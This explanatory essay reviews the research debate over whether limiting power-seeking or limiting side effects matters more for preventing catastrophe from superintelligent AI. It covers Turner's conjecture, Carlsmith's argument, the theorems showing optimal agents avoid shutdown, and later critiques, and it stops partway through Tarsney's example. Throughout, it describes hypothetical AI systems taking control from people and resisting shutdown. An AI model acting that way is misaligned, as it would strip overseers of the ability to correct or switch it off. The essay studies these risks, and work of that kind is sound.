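# Impact measures or limits on power-seeking: which matters more for preventing catastrophe from superintelligent AI

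## What is the disagreement about?

AI safety researchers have proposed two kinds of penalty to keep a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds humans at nearly every task requiring thought, from causing a catastrophe. One penalises the system for gaining power, and the other penalises it for having large effects on the world, whether or not it gains anything by them. Alex Turner and Victoria Krakovna debated the two in 2020 in the comments on "Conclusion to 'Reframing Impact'", the last essay in Turner's series on what makes an AI system's action a big deal.

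Turner was a graduate student at Oregon State University. Krakovna was a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Daniel Filan gave these affiliations in his separate interviews with them on the podcast AXRP (2021). Both researchers had already published methods for limiting the damage an AI system does while it carries out a task, so they shared most of their assumptions.

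Krakovna first objected to a change Turner made to his method late in the series. Earlier versions penalised an AI system for changing its ability to achieve randomly chosen goals, while the final version penalised it only for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. Krakovna thought a good measure had to prevent ordinary damage, and she expected the final version to do this badly. Turner agreed that it would, but replied that he had designed it for superintelligent systems and that power-seeking "might be the primary avenue to impact for sufficiently intelligent systems". Krakovna accepted that power-seeking was important to address but was uncertain that it would be the main route to impact. She argued that the world is fragile and that a system could set off a disaster without taking anything over, for instance by letting a virus escape from a laboratory.

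### The terms of the argument

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a score. The reward function sets the score and, in theory, defines the agent's goal. A bonus for every phone sold is something like a reward function for a shop's staff. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as a commuter's rule of taking the bus when it rains and cycling when it is dry. An optimal policy earns the most expected reward. Turner's argument is mainly about optimal policies, on the assumption that a very capable system would come close to one.

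A side effect is a change to the world that the task does not require and the reward function does not score. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, gave the example of a robot that carries boxes and breaks a vase in its path when it could easily have gone around. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalize breaking it, but a room contains many other things the robot could damage. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, doubted that anyone could list them all. They also pointed out that an agent rewarded only for moving a box may do major damage elsewhere for a tiny advantage in moving it. The designer therefore has to specify what the agent should not do as well as what it should do (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*).

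An impact measure is an attempt to avoid writing that list. It is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Similarly, a landlord may base the deduction from a tenant's deposit on how far the flat differs from its condition at the start of the tenancy, allowing for the wear that any tenant would have caused. *Impact regularisation* means multiplying the impact measure by a weight and subtracting the result from the agent's reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) presents this penalty as a coarse approximation to the part of the reward function about leaving the rest of the world alone, which the designer could not write down.

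Turner proposed measuring change by attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current position. A traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are late for work, but Turner (2019) noted in *Deducing Impact* that nobody else much cares. The jam lowers only the commuters' attainable utility. On this view, impact does not depend on how much matter moves, so a bomb that explodes in an empty desert has almost no impact on anybody. New information can also have no impact. In the discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, another essay in the series, a reader brought up a taxi driver who does not mind where the next customer wants to go. The address completely changes the driver's route, but Turner replied that it has no impact in this sense because the driver is still just as able to get what he wants.

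Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Savings are a mild form of power, since they help whether their owner later decides to study, emigrate or open a bakery. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would want the same means. For example, an aspiring surgeon and an aspiring cellist both need to stay alive and pay the rent. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power, usually for the sake of something else.

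Turner and Krakovna both defined a catastrophe as an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. Turner conjectured that when an AI system's goals differ from ours, its optimal policies tend to cause such events because of incentives to seek power. He called this the catastrophic convergence conjecture. Krakovna said she was not convinced that it holds.

### Turner's two purposes

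In another online discussion, Turner explained why he and other researchers so often talked past each other. He wrote that impact measures have at least two purposes. One is to stop catastrophic power-seeking by highly capable systems, and another is to penalise undesirable side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thought most people had side effects in mind when they considered impact measures. He usually had power-seeking in mind, because he thought preventing side effects was hopeless unless someone also prevented power-seeking, at least if the agent is superhuman.

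He argued for this in his exchange with Krakovna. A sufficiently intelligent system might work out that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and so avoid breaking them only as long as people have power over it. If the system can take that power away, no penalty for small damage will work for long. A designer who cannot deal with power-seeking certainly cannot deal with both power-seeking and side effects.

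This argument is persuasive about which problem to work on first, but it does much less to show that solving the power problem would be enough. A system that avoids breaking vases to stay out of trouble avoids only the damage that it foresees and that people would notice in time to object to. Krakovna raised a related point with SafeLife, a simulated game world that researchers use to test whether agents cause side effects. Suppose that all she cares about in the game is its green patterns, and the agent destroys every one of them so that she can never make more. The agent would have destroyed everything she cared about there without seeking power. Turner answered that his conjecture concerned agents in the real world, or in a similarly complex environment with several agents, not SafeLife. His reply addresses this counterexample but leaves open whether the real world also contains things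 that a system could ruin for good without gaining power.

Turner also had a practical reason for his preference. He expected that a clean solution to power-seeking, if one exists, would need no information about what people value, while a full solution to side effects would need some. An agent's own abilities give no information about how people weigh cats against pigeons, and a vase broken on the far side of the planet would not reduce the agent's options. Nobody knows how to write a description of human values, so a safeguard that works without one would be very useful.

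Amodei and colleagues had already proposed both kinds of penalty in 2016, one on changes to the environment and another on influence, meaning an agent's potential to affect its surroundings. Their example of influence was a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never intends to use the water there, people would prefer that it leave the bucket outside. They wanted to limit influence to prevent side effects, whereas in 2020 Turner treated power as the main danger in its own right.

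### Three claims that the debate runs together

The disagreement mixes three questions. The first is whether a superintelligent system would cause a catastrophe by gaining power or by doing damage that brings it no power. The second is what quantity a safeguard should penalise. The third is whether anyone can build a penalty that a very intelligent system cannot dodge but that still lets it do something useful.

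The forecast of how catastrophe would happen is separate from the choice of what to limit, though people tend to accept or reject them together. Somebody who expects catastrophe to come through accidental damage might still want to penalise influence, since a system that never gets into a position to do great damage will not do it by accident. Somebody else might agree that power is the right thing to limit but think the available measures of it are bad. Amodei and colleagues looked at one called *empowerment*, which measures, in bits of information, how precisely an agent's actions control what happens next. If an agent can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses, it has one bit of empowerment, because it has two options. If a bystander merely writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is at the maximum. A simple penalty on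 empowerment could even reward an agent for smashing a vase, since it would then have one fewer option.

Turner, too, was more confident about the danger and about what to penalise than about finding a simple formula to prevent catastrophe. At the end of the series he put 70% on the catastrophic convergence conjecture. He put 65% on the claim that, for superhuman systems, it is better to penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal than for becoming more able to achieve other goals. But he put only 25% on there being a simple formula that avoids catastrophe, even assuming that the system pursues the reward function it receives.

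Turner's confidence in impact limits fell further. Speaking to Filan on AXRP in September 2021, he still believed, based on his mathematical work on power-seeking, that very few objectives would avoid catastrophe if a system maximised them. But he was no longer excited about impact limits as a way to make such systems safe. Even if designers had a working knob for how much impact a system may have, he said, competing firms would keep turning it up. He added that impact limits do not address *inner alignment*, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designers meant to give it. By 2022, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he called his method "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. Krakovna's interests have moved too. Her MATS profile page, *Victoria Krakovna*, lists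 power-seeking incentives and side effects as past research, and deceptive alignment and AI control as her current focus.

Krakovna's objections in 2020 also address different claims. Her objection about the escaped virus concerns the forecast, while her insistence that a good impact measure must prevent side effects concerns what to penalise. She also objected to the formula itself, and this objection would stand even if she agreed with Turner about everything else. She argued that a penalty defined by the agent's own goal sets the task and the penalty directly against each other, and thought this would probably produce an agent that either does nothing or simply maximises its reward.

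### A strawberry on a plate

Turner told Krakovna that he often thought about what design would give an agent reason to put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. Even this trivial task can be dangerous, because an agent rewarded only for the strawberry can always make success a little more certain by preventing anyone from moving the plate or switching the agent off. The more the agent controls, the more certain success becomes, and its reward function includes no penalty for any of this.

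Krakovna proposed turning the task into an experiment in a simulated environment, where the agent could put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. She wanted to see Turner's final method produce the first behaviour, but worried that changing the weight of the penalty would only switch the agent between takeover and inaction.

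Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the modest plan succeeds 95% of the time and the takeover plan always succeeds, so their expected rewards are 0.95 and 1, against 0 for doing nothing. The designers' measure of power assigns 1 unit to the modest plan and 100 units to the takeover. They multiply the units by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. Takeover still scores highest if the weight is below about 0.0005, and doing nothing scores highest if it is above 0.95. In the wide range between, the agent chooses the modest plan and puts the strawberry on the plate without taking over. Now suppose the agent finds a way to take over that measures only 1 unit. Takeover then scores higher than the modest plan at every weight, and doing nothing scores highest once the weight passes 1, so no weight makes the agent choose the modest plan.

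Nobody had run such an experiment when Krakovna and Turner were writing. As far as Krakovna could tell, Turner had tried the final method only in one small simulation, in which an agent could disable its own off-switch. Turner conceded that nobody had thoroughly validated the method.

Her three behaviours differ in power and in whether the task gets done, which is reasonable for a test of power-seeking. But they leave out the case where the system puts the strawberry on the plate and takes over nothing, yet does enormous, irreversible damage along the way that leaves it no more powerful than before. A perfect measure of power would rate that outcome as highly as the modest success, while a good measure of side effects would rate it lower.

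## Why would catastrophe come mainly through power-seeking?

Turner's argument starts from the definition of catastrophe that he shared with Krakovna, the destruction of people's ability to get what they want. He called a catastrophe *objective* if it destroys this ability for many agents with very different goals. After a large asteroid strike, for example, hardly anyone could achieve their goals, whether they wanted to cure malaria or collect stamps. Other events are catastrophes only for agents with peculiar goals. Turner imagined an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, so the first tied shoe would be a catastrophe for that agent but would not affect anyone else.

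Turner thought human goals are much less delicate. When something bad happens in one place, people can still build a better future elsewhere, as long as they have energy, resources, time and competence. He considered a trauma that left people unable to get what they want but did not affect trout or machines, which looks like a catastrophe for human values alone. He argued that traumatised people would also be worse at surviving, or at building red cubes if they ever wanted to, so they would have lost power in general. A reader objected that people care so much about extreme suffering, and so regret events like the Holocaust, that the past can permanently spoil things for them. That may be true, but regret rarely destroys what people can still do, so most such events would not be catastrophes in Turner's sense.

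### From catastrophe to power

The catastrophic convergence conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Turner called a reward function aligned if all of its optimal policies do what people want. He counted only policies that stay optimal as the agent gives more and more weight to future rewards.

Turner derived the conjecture from two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term prospects stay reasonably good while people still control the future, so a catastrophe must involve people losing that control. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take control from people only to gain power for its own goal. For example, a system that makes paperclips would have this incentive because people use steel and electricity that it could use, and they might switch it off. Turner said he was fairly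 sure of the second claim.

Part of the conjecture follows from the definitions of catastrophe and power, which make every catastrophe a loss of human power. Only Turner's explanation of the loss needs evidence, namely that the system takes power from people to gain it for itself.

Turner was interested in the conjecture mainly because, if power-seeking incentives are what make optimal policies catastrophic, an agent without those incentives has no reason to cause a catastrophe. A designer could remove the incentives by penalizing the agent for gaining power.

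Another reader pointed out that the conjecture's published wording does not support this step. People who teleport to the moon tend to die because of the lack of oxygen, but with oxygen they would still die from the near-vacuum. To infer that removing the incentive to seek power would prevent catastrophe, Turner needs the stronger claim that if an optimal policy is catastrophic and the goal is not evil, then power-seeking is the reason. Turner said in the discussion that this was what he meant. However, he also listed exceptions to the conjecture, so he can conclude at most that removing the incentive would usually prevent catastrophe.

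### What the conjecture leaves out

Some unaligned goals, such as one that rewards an agent most for doing nothing, make the agent useless but cause no catastrophe. An "evil" reward function, which rewards harm to people for its own sake, leads to catastrophe directly. Turner also accepted that an AI system could trigger a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. He considered only one capable system acting on the world, and set aside the risks that arise when many developers deploy such systems. He also restricted the conjecture to the real world and environments of similar complexity, since even a perfect player of a simple game like noughts and crosses does not seize power.

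This is why the conjecture includes the words "tend to". It is a claim about which incentives usually make catastrophic policies optimal, so one counterexample does not refute it. Similarly, the claim that people tend to steal cars to sell them is informative even though a few joyriders steal them for fun.

The argument for leaving accidents out is reasonable, but it applies to only one of two kinds of accident. Designers might build a system that has no reason to cause a catastrophe, but nobody can guarantee that a system will never make a mistake, and a more intelligent system should make fewer of them. Greater intelligence would therefore help a grid controller avoid causing a blackout that counts as a failure under its own goal. But the controller might also predict damage that doesn't count against its goal and go ahead anyway. Greater intelligence would not prevent this, because the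 system has made no mistake by its own standard.

Turner's footnote to his estimate for the conjecture has a similar gap. He wrote that there seems to be a dichotomy between goals that reward catastrophe directly and goals that reward it indirectly through power-seeking, though he added that Krakovna had offered intuitions to the contrary. Both kinds of goal give a system a reason to cause catastrophe, so the dichotomy leaves out catastrophes that the system has no reason either to cause or to avoid.

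### How sure was Turner?

Turner's method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The idealised version assumes that somebody has found the right way to measure power and the right weight for the penalty, so that the agent pursues its goal without gaining power. Turner put 70% on the conjecture being true, and 85% on idealised AUP preventing catastrophe if it is. Together, these imply about 60% confidence that the conjecture is true and that idealised AUP would prevent catastrophe.

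The other 40% is not Turner's probability of disaster, because idealised AUP might also work if the conjecture is false, and he gave no number for that case. The overall chance of success could be anywhere from 59.5%, if it never works in that case, to 89.5%, if it always does. His estimates also concern a method that nobody knows how to build.

Turner gave a 75% probability to the claim that agents trained by powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary reward signals generally try to take over the world. He based this partly on his theorems about power-seeking, although he noted that they apply only to optimal policies in environments the agent can observe completely.

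He later came to doubt the whole framing of the problem. On AXRP he told Filan that people and their goals are not necessarily well described as maximising an objective, and that maximisation seemed an unnatural way to get the properties we want from a very capable AI system. He has since added a warning to his original argument that it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying goals. In his view, reward is a signal that changes a system during training, and the system need not end up wanting reward. If he is right, we may learn little about what trained systems will try to do by studying optimal policies.

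### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also concluded that power-seeking is the main danger, but relied much less on optimal policies. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he examined whether misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. David Thorstad describes the fear that power-seeking systems will permanently disempower humanity as one leading reason to worry about existential risk from AI in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

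Carlsmith considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. And their models are good enough to predict roughly what would happen if they gained power over people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does not qualify because its model covers only the board. A system could have all three without being superintelligent, because it has to outperform humans only at some tasks, whereas a superintelligent system would outperform them at nearly everything.

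His argument has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do a great deal of harm, for example more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
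5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

All six premises have to hold, so the conclusion cannot be more probable than the least probable premise. Carlsmith estimated the probability that they all hold at about 5% in April 2021 and more than 10% in May 2022. These figures cover only catastrophe through power-seeking, so they do not show that it is more likely than catastrophe by another route.

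Carlsmith concentrated on power-seeking because he thought people could usually stop other kinds of damage. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or resist the clean-up crew. He imagined an AI system that is supposed to send electricity to two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the system does not hack into more computers or resist when engineers take it off the grid. Such a system can do only as much harm as its existing power allows. Carlsmith therefore found it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened everyone.

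Turner asked why a system would cause a catastrophe, while Carlsmith asked whether people could stop one. Carlsmith's argument works well for damage that builds up slowly or recurs, since the engineers can repair the grid controller after the first storm. It is weaker if the damage is complete before anyone can react, or if the system already has enough power to do enormous harm. Turner said in discussion that a powerful agent is not a big worry if it has not been catastrophic so far, because the danger comes when power changes hands. That is plausible for takeovers, but the danger from accidents depends more on how much a system already controls.

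### When would a system try to take over?

Carlsmith did not think that every misaligned planner must seek power. The grid system might plan cleverly to send all the electricity to one town and never consider plans for gaining power. Training might produce such a system, because designers would try to train away any power-seeking they could see. But he thought this would be delicate, since the system would have to keep overlooking plans it could recognise as useful. He also answered the objection that most people are not especially power-hungry. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few try to start a billion-dollar company, which suggests that how much people seek power depends partly on how easy it is to get.

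In an essay published in February 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. How easily a system could gain power is central to his later account, because power can be useful to a system without being worth the effort of getting it. A system will seek power in a dangerous way only if its plans guide its behaviour, it considers plans for gaining power, and it cares about outcomes far enough ahead to get power and then use it. A system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, however helpful they would be.

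Even then, seeking power has to be the system's best option overall. Carlsmith compared the system to an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company but would then have to live in hiding. She has to weigh how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the money is worth 10 to her and keeping her job is worth 2. Lying and stealing count as −3 whether or not she succeeds, and failure counts as another −8. If she has an even chance of success, theft is worth 5 − 3 − 4 = −2, which is less than the 2 from keeping her job, so she stays honest. If her chance is 99%, theft is worth 9.9 − 3 − 0.08 = 6.82, so she steals, even though her values are the same.

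Carlsmith thought the classic argument for AI takeover assumes a system in a position like that 99% case, with such an advantage over the rest of civilisation that it can take over easily and in many different ways. It can ignore the consequences of failure, and if it objects to one method, such as killing, it can probably find another, so it needs only a slight preference for taking over. Without this advantage, he thought, the argument is much less clear, even for superintelligent systems. He found it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent system would have such an advantage if AI progress were very fast. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new system.

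Carlsmith's doubts about how often capable systems would seek power do not make accidents from side effects any less likely. If takeover turns out to be difficult, total risk falls, but accidents make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Power-seekers with different goals

Power-seeking by an AI system endangers people mainly because the system and people need the same resources. Turner illustrated this with two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their reward functions are identical, but they compete because each could gain power by dethroning the other. Two agents that are each rewarded for drinking coffee will likewise compete for the coffee. Most agents want power only as a means to other goals, but Turner thought they usually compete in the same way.

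On this view, power-seeking becomes catastrophic when power-seekers with different goals meet. People are among them, because we also want land, energy and a say in what happens. Turner later wrote that the danger from power-seeking also depends on the agent's environment and is not intrinsic to the alignment problem. A system alone on a distant planet could gather all the resources there without hurting anyone.

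But conflicting goals are not enough for a catastrophe. Firms, neighbours and countries compete for power constantly, and they often settle on trade, laws or an uneasy truce because fighting would hurt both sides and either might lose. Competition for power is most dangerous when one side can win without losing much. Carlsmith identified the same condition in the classic argument.

### How much counts as power-seeking?

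Whether the conjecture is true depends heavily on how widely we define power-seeking. Carlsmith wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and suggested that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. He cited OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek as a rudimentary case of an AI system discovering the value of resources. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the ramps and lock them away so that the seekers could not climb in. A child who pulls the ladder up into a treehouse does much the same thing, but few people would call that power-seeking.

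If any use of resources counts as power-seeking, the conjecture is nearly true by definition, because a system that causes a global disaster must have used some tools, materials or knowledge. In Krakovna's example of the escaped virus, the AI system would have sought power as soon as it read a biology textbook. But the conjecture would then be little help in choosing a safeguard, since penalising this kind of power would discourage almost all useful work. Krakovna complained that Turner's final method would penalise the system for reading the textbooks but not for causing the pandemic.

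If only control over people counts as power, the conjecture is a much stronger claim, and it can be false. The virus could kill nearly everyone without giving the system control over anybody. Enough plausible cases like this would refute the conjecture.

Turner's own position was somewhere in between. A reader asked whether an AI system meant to invent a better solar cell may study materials science, since knowledge is power. Turner replied that it depends on how much power this gains compared with other plans, and that the agent would prefer plans that do not gain unnecessary power. In another discussion, he compared the agent to a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. A sceptic asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to better steel to reduce defects. Turner agreed that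 these were good questions. He still felt there was a natural concept behind his example, but he did not give a definition that answers them.

His proposal could work without a perfect boundary. He suggested that designers could start with a harsh penalty and relax it until the agent chose a reasonable plan, and that this would avoid catastrophe if catastrophic plans require far more power than reasonable ones, for example ten times as much. A takeover probably meets that condition. The escaped virus does not, because a laboratory system needs about the same power to design a virus that escapes as one that stays in its flask.

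## Do the mathematical results on power-seeking support that view?

Turner's confidence that capable AI systems would seek power came partly from theorems he proved with several colleagues. Their main result is that, in many simple environments, most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open and avoid being switched off. The critics accept the proofs but dispute how much we can infer from them about the systems people might build.

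### What the theorems mean by power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states and always knows which one it is in. Each state gives it a reward, and its current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent values later rewards, from 0 for an agent that looks only one step ahead to nearly 1 for a very patient one.

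For a given reward function R, the optimal value of a state s is the most discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from there, written V*(s, γ). This is the agent's attainable utility for one particular goal. Power covers many goals, so Turner and colleagues averaged the optimal value over a distribution of reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

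The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the reward for its current state. The factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents, whose total reward would otherwise grow without limit. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a power of 1, whatever its discount rate.

One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states in which the agent has more power. This definition covers actions as different as staying switched on and conquering a continent. The measure of power also depends on the distribution of goals it averages over. If the only goal in that distribution is to be switched off, the agent has the most power when it is off.

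### One end state or three

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The first leads to a single end state, in which the agent is off. The second leads to a room where the agent can choose any of three other end states. The agent stays in its end state forever and does not discount later rewards, so only that state's reward matters. We draw the rewards of the four end states independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

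Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best one lies behind the second button with probability 3/4, so an optimal policy presses that button with the same probability.

The power behind each button is the average reward of the best end state available there. The best of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so the power is 1/2 behind the first button, which leads to one end state, and 3/4 behind the second, which leads to three. The probability that an optimal policy presses the second button is also 3/4, but only because the first button leads to a single end state. If the first button led to two, the powers would be 2/3 and 3/4, and an optimal policy would press the second button with probability 3/5.

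The main point holds without uniform rewards. We can assign any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the largest reward behind the first button, and the other 18 put it behind the second.

Turner and colleagues generalised this way of counting. Suppose one set of options contains a copy of another, so we can pair every option in the smaller set with one in the larger. If a reward function makes the smaller set best, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes the larger set best. So whichever reward function we start from, the larger set is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller one. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most reward functions".

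The result applies to shutdown because an agent that is off usually cannot reach any other state, while an agent that is on can reach many. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost that is about to kill the player, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

### How strong are the assumptions?

The theorems assume optimal policies, complete observation and a finite environment, and the result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. The larger set of options must also contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and irregular randomness in the environment can easily break this condition. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real tasks rarely meet these conditions and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to generalise, but said they had not proved that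 superintelligent systems will seek power.

Optimal policies do not always seek power, even though power is the ability to get reward and optimal policies get the most reward. The theorems are therefore not true by definition. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Similarly, flying through a large hub airport gives a passenger more destinations to choose from but is a detour on the way to most of them.

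The theorems also answer a common objection, raised by some researchers, that people fear power-seeking AI only because they imagine machines have human instincts. The agent with two buttons has no instincts, and it still usually avoids being switched off. Carlsmith gave a similar reply in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, saying that the argument relies on power being useful for achieving objectives, not on any likeness between AI systems and people. But he took more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that evolution never tried to make humans indifferent to power, and it may not be very hard for developers who do try to train AI systems that way.

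### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally. They called a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and values these at 10, 5 and 0, so he chooses to die. If we swap death's value with the cherry's or the apple's, he chooses to live. So for every setting that makes him die, there are two that make him survive.

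In general, if n swaps each redirect the agent to the larger set of outcomes, and no two swaps produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In the button example, n is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

This holds even if the agent does not maximise anything. Turner and Tadepalli described a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and makes Pac-Man die only if the number is 1, and that rule is retargetable too. The theorem does not cover a rule that makes him die whatever its settings, because that rule is not retargetable.

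Whether an agent tends to survive also depends on what its settings control. Suppose that four of the player's five moves in the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* are fatal in the current position. If the settings only determine which move the agent prefers, most settings will lead it to choose a fatal one. The agent tends to survive only if the settings determine its preferences about what happens later, such as which room it ends up in. Turner and Tadepalli thought that the first kind of agent was less worrying but also less useful.

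They speculated that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, does not explore well enough to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward can send it to another room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game, so different rewards could send it to different places. In 2022 they thought agents did not resist shutdown because the agents were not competent enough, and that this would change as agents improved.

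This result makes it much harder to dismiss the earlier theorems as relevant only to perfect agents. But it still gives all possible settings equal weight, while developers choose settings deliberately.

### Training and new situations

Krakovna had doubted Turner's conjecture about catastrophe, but she took up this problem with Janos Kramar, a colleague at DeepMind. Their 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. There are usually many such goals. In the game CoinRun, an agent learns to run through a level and collect a coin at the end. Its behaviour is optimal both for getting the coin and for reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

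Krakovna and Kramar then supposed that the agent enters a new situation, from which it can never return to any state it visited in training, and has to choose whether to shut down. Training has not tested the rewards of these new states, so we can swap the rewards of any two and the new goal will fit the training just as well.

In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can revisit some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, the shutdown reward must be higher than that of any state a patient agent could revisit often enough. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any one of these states produces a goal that favours staying on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, that is at least 90%.

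The weak point is the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit the training data. Training usually affects how a system behaves in unfamiliar cases, which is why people train systems on examples. A robot that has learned to stop on request in a thousand kitchens will probably also stop in a garage. Krakovna and Kramar listed the assumption among their simplifications and hoped that others would investigate how likely it is to hold. Their theorem does show that perfect behaviour in training cannot by itself guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown in a new situation.

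### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems establish much less than the argument for catastrophe needs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what the agent would actually do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Supporting the fear of takeover requires showing that many intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

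The theorems show that agents with most goals would rather stay on than be turned off. But an agent could stay on by doing useful work that nobody wants to interrupt. An agent that wants to save the whales has reason to put itself in a good position to do so, and this counts as seeking power in the formal sense.

Thorstad also imagines giving the agent access to Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most goals. In the two-button example, suppose the first button still switches the agent off, but now leads to ten end states that differ only in the colour of a standby light. If we draw the reward of each end state independently, as before, the best of the 13 end states lies behind the first button with probability 10/13, or about 77%,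 so being switched off is now optimal for most reward functions.

It is far more plausible that a sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same, and value them similarly, than that coloured lights are an easy solution to the shutdown problem. But then we cannot predict what an agent will do just by counting states. A defender could reply that most goals distinguish between states of the outside world, such as how many houses are standing, and do not depend on the colour of a light. That seems right, but it is an assumption about goals that needs a separate argument.

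He also objects to the swaps themselves. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we rearrange these values at random, 18 of the 24 arrangements give a crime the highest value, as in the example with the buttons. But this does not mean he could easily have become a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign the values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would not make that outcome any more likely.

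In his earlier paper, Thorstad objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. He argued that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will really make, not what would happen if they used no judgement. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

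Thorstad is more optimistic about training. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a system can understand why the plan is wrong, but only weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when pursuing a goal of its own. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and the argument that AI would take over requires only that it lack the motivation.

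His objections succeed against attempts to derive a probability of takeover from the theorems. They do not show that takeover is unlikely, because rejecting an argument for power-seeking is not the same as giving evidence against power-seeking.

### When power is almost absolute

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis with a different model. He considers an agent that makes a finite series of choices leading to a final outcome, and measures its power by the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. If one position lets the agent do everything another allows and more, an agent whose goals we do not know is more likely to choose the first. Survival is an example, because an agent that survives can usually get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

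Real choices rarely work this way, because each option rules out some things that another would allow. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

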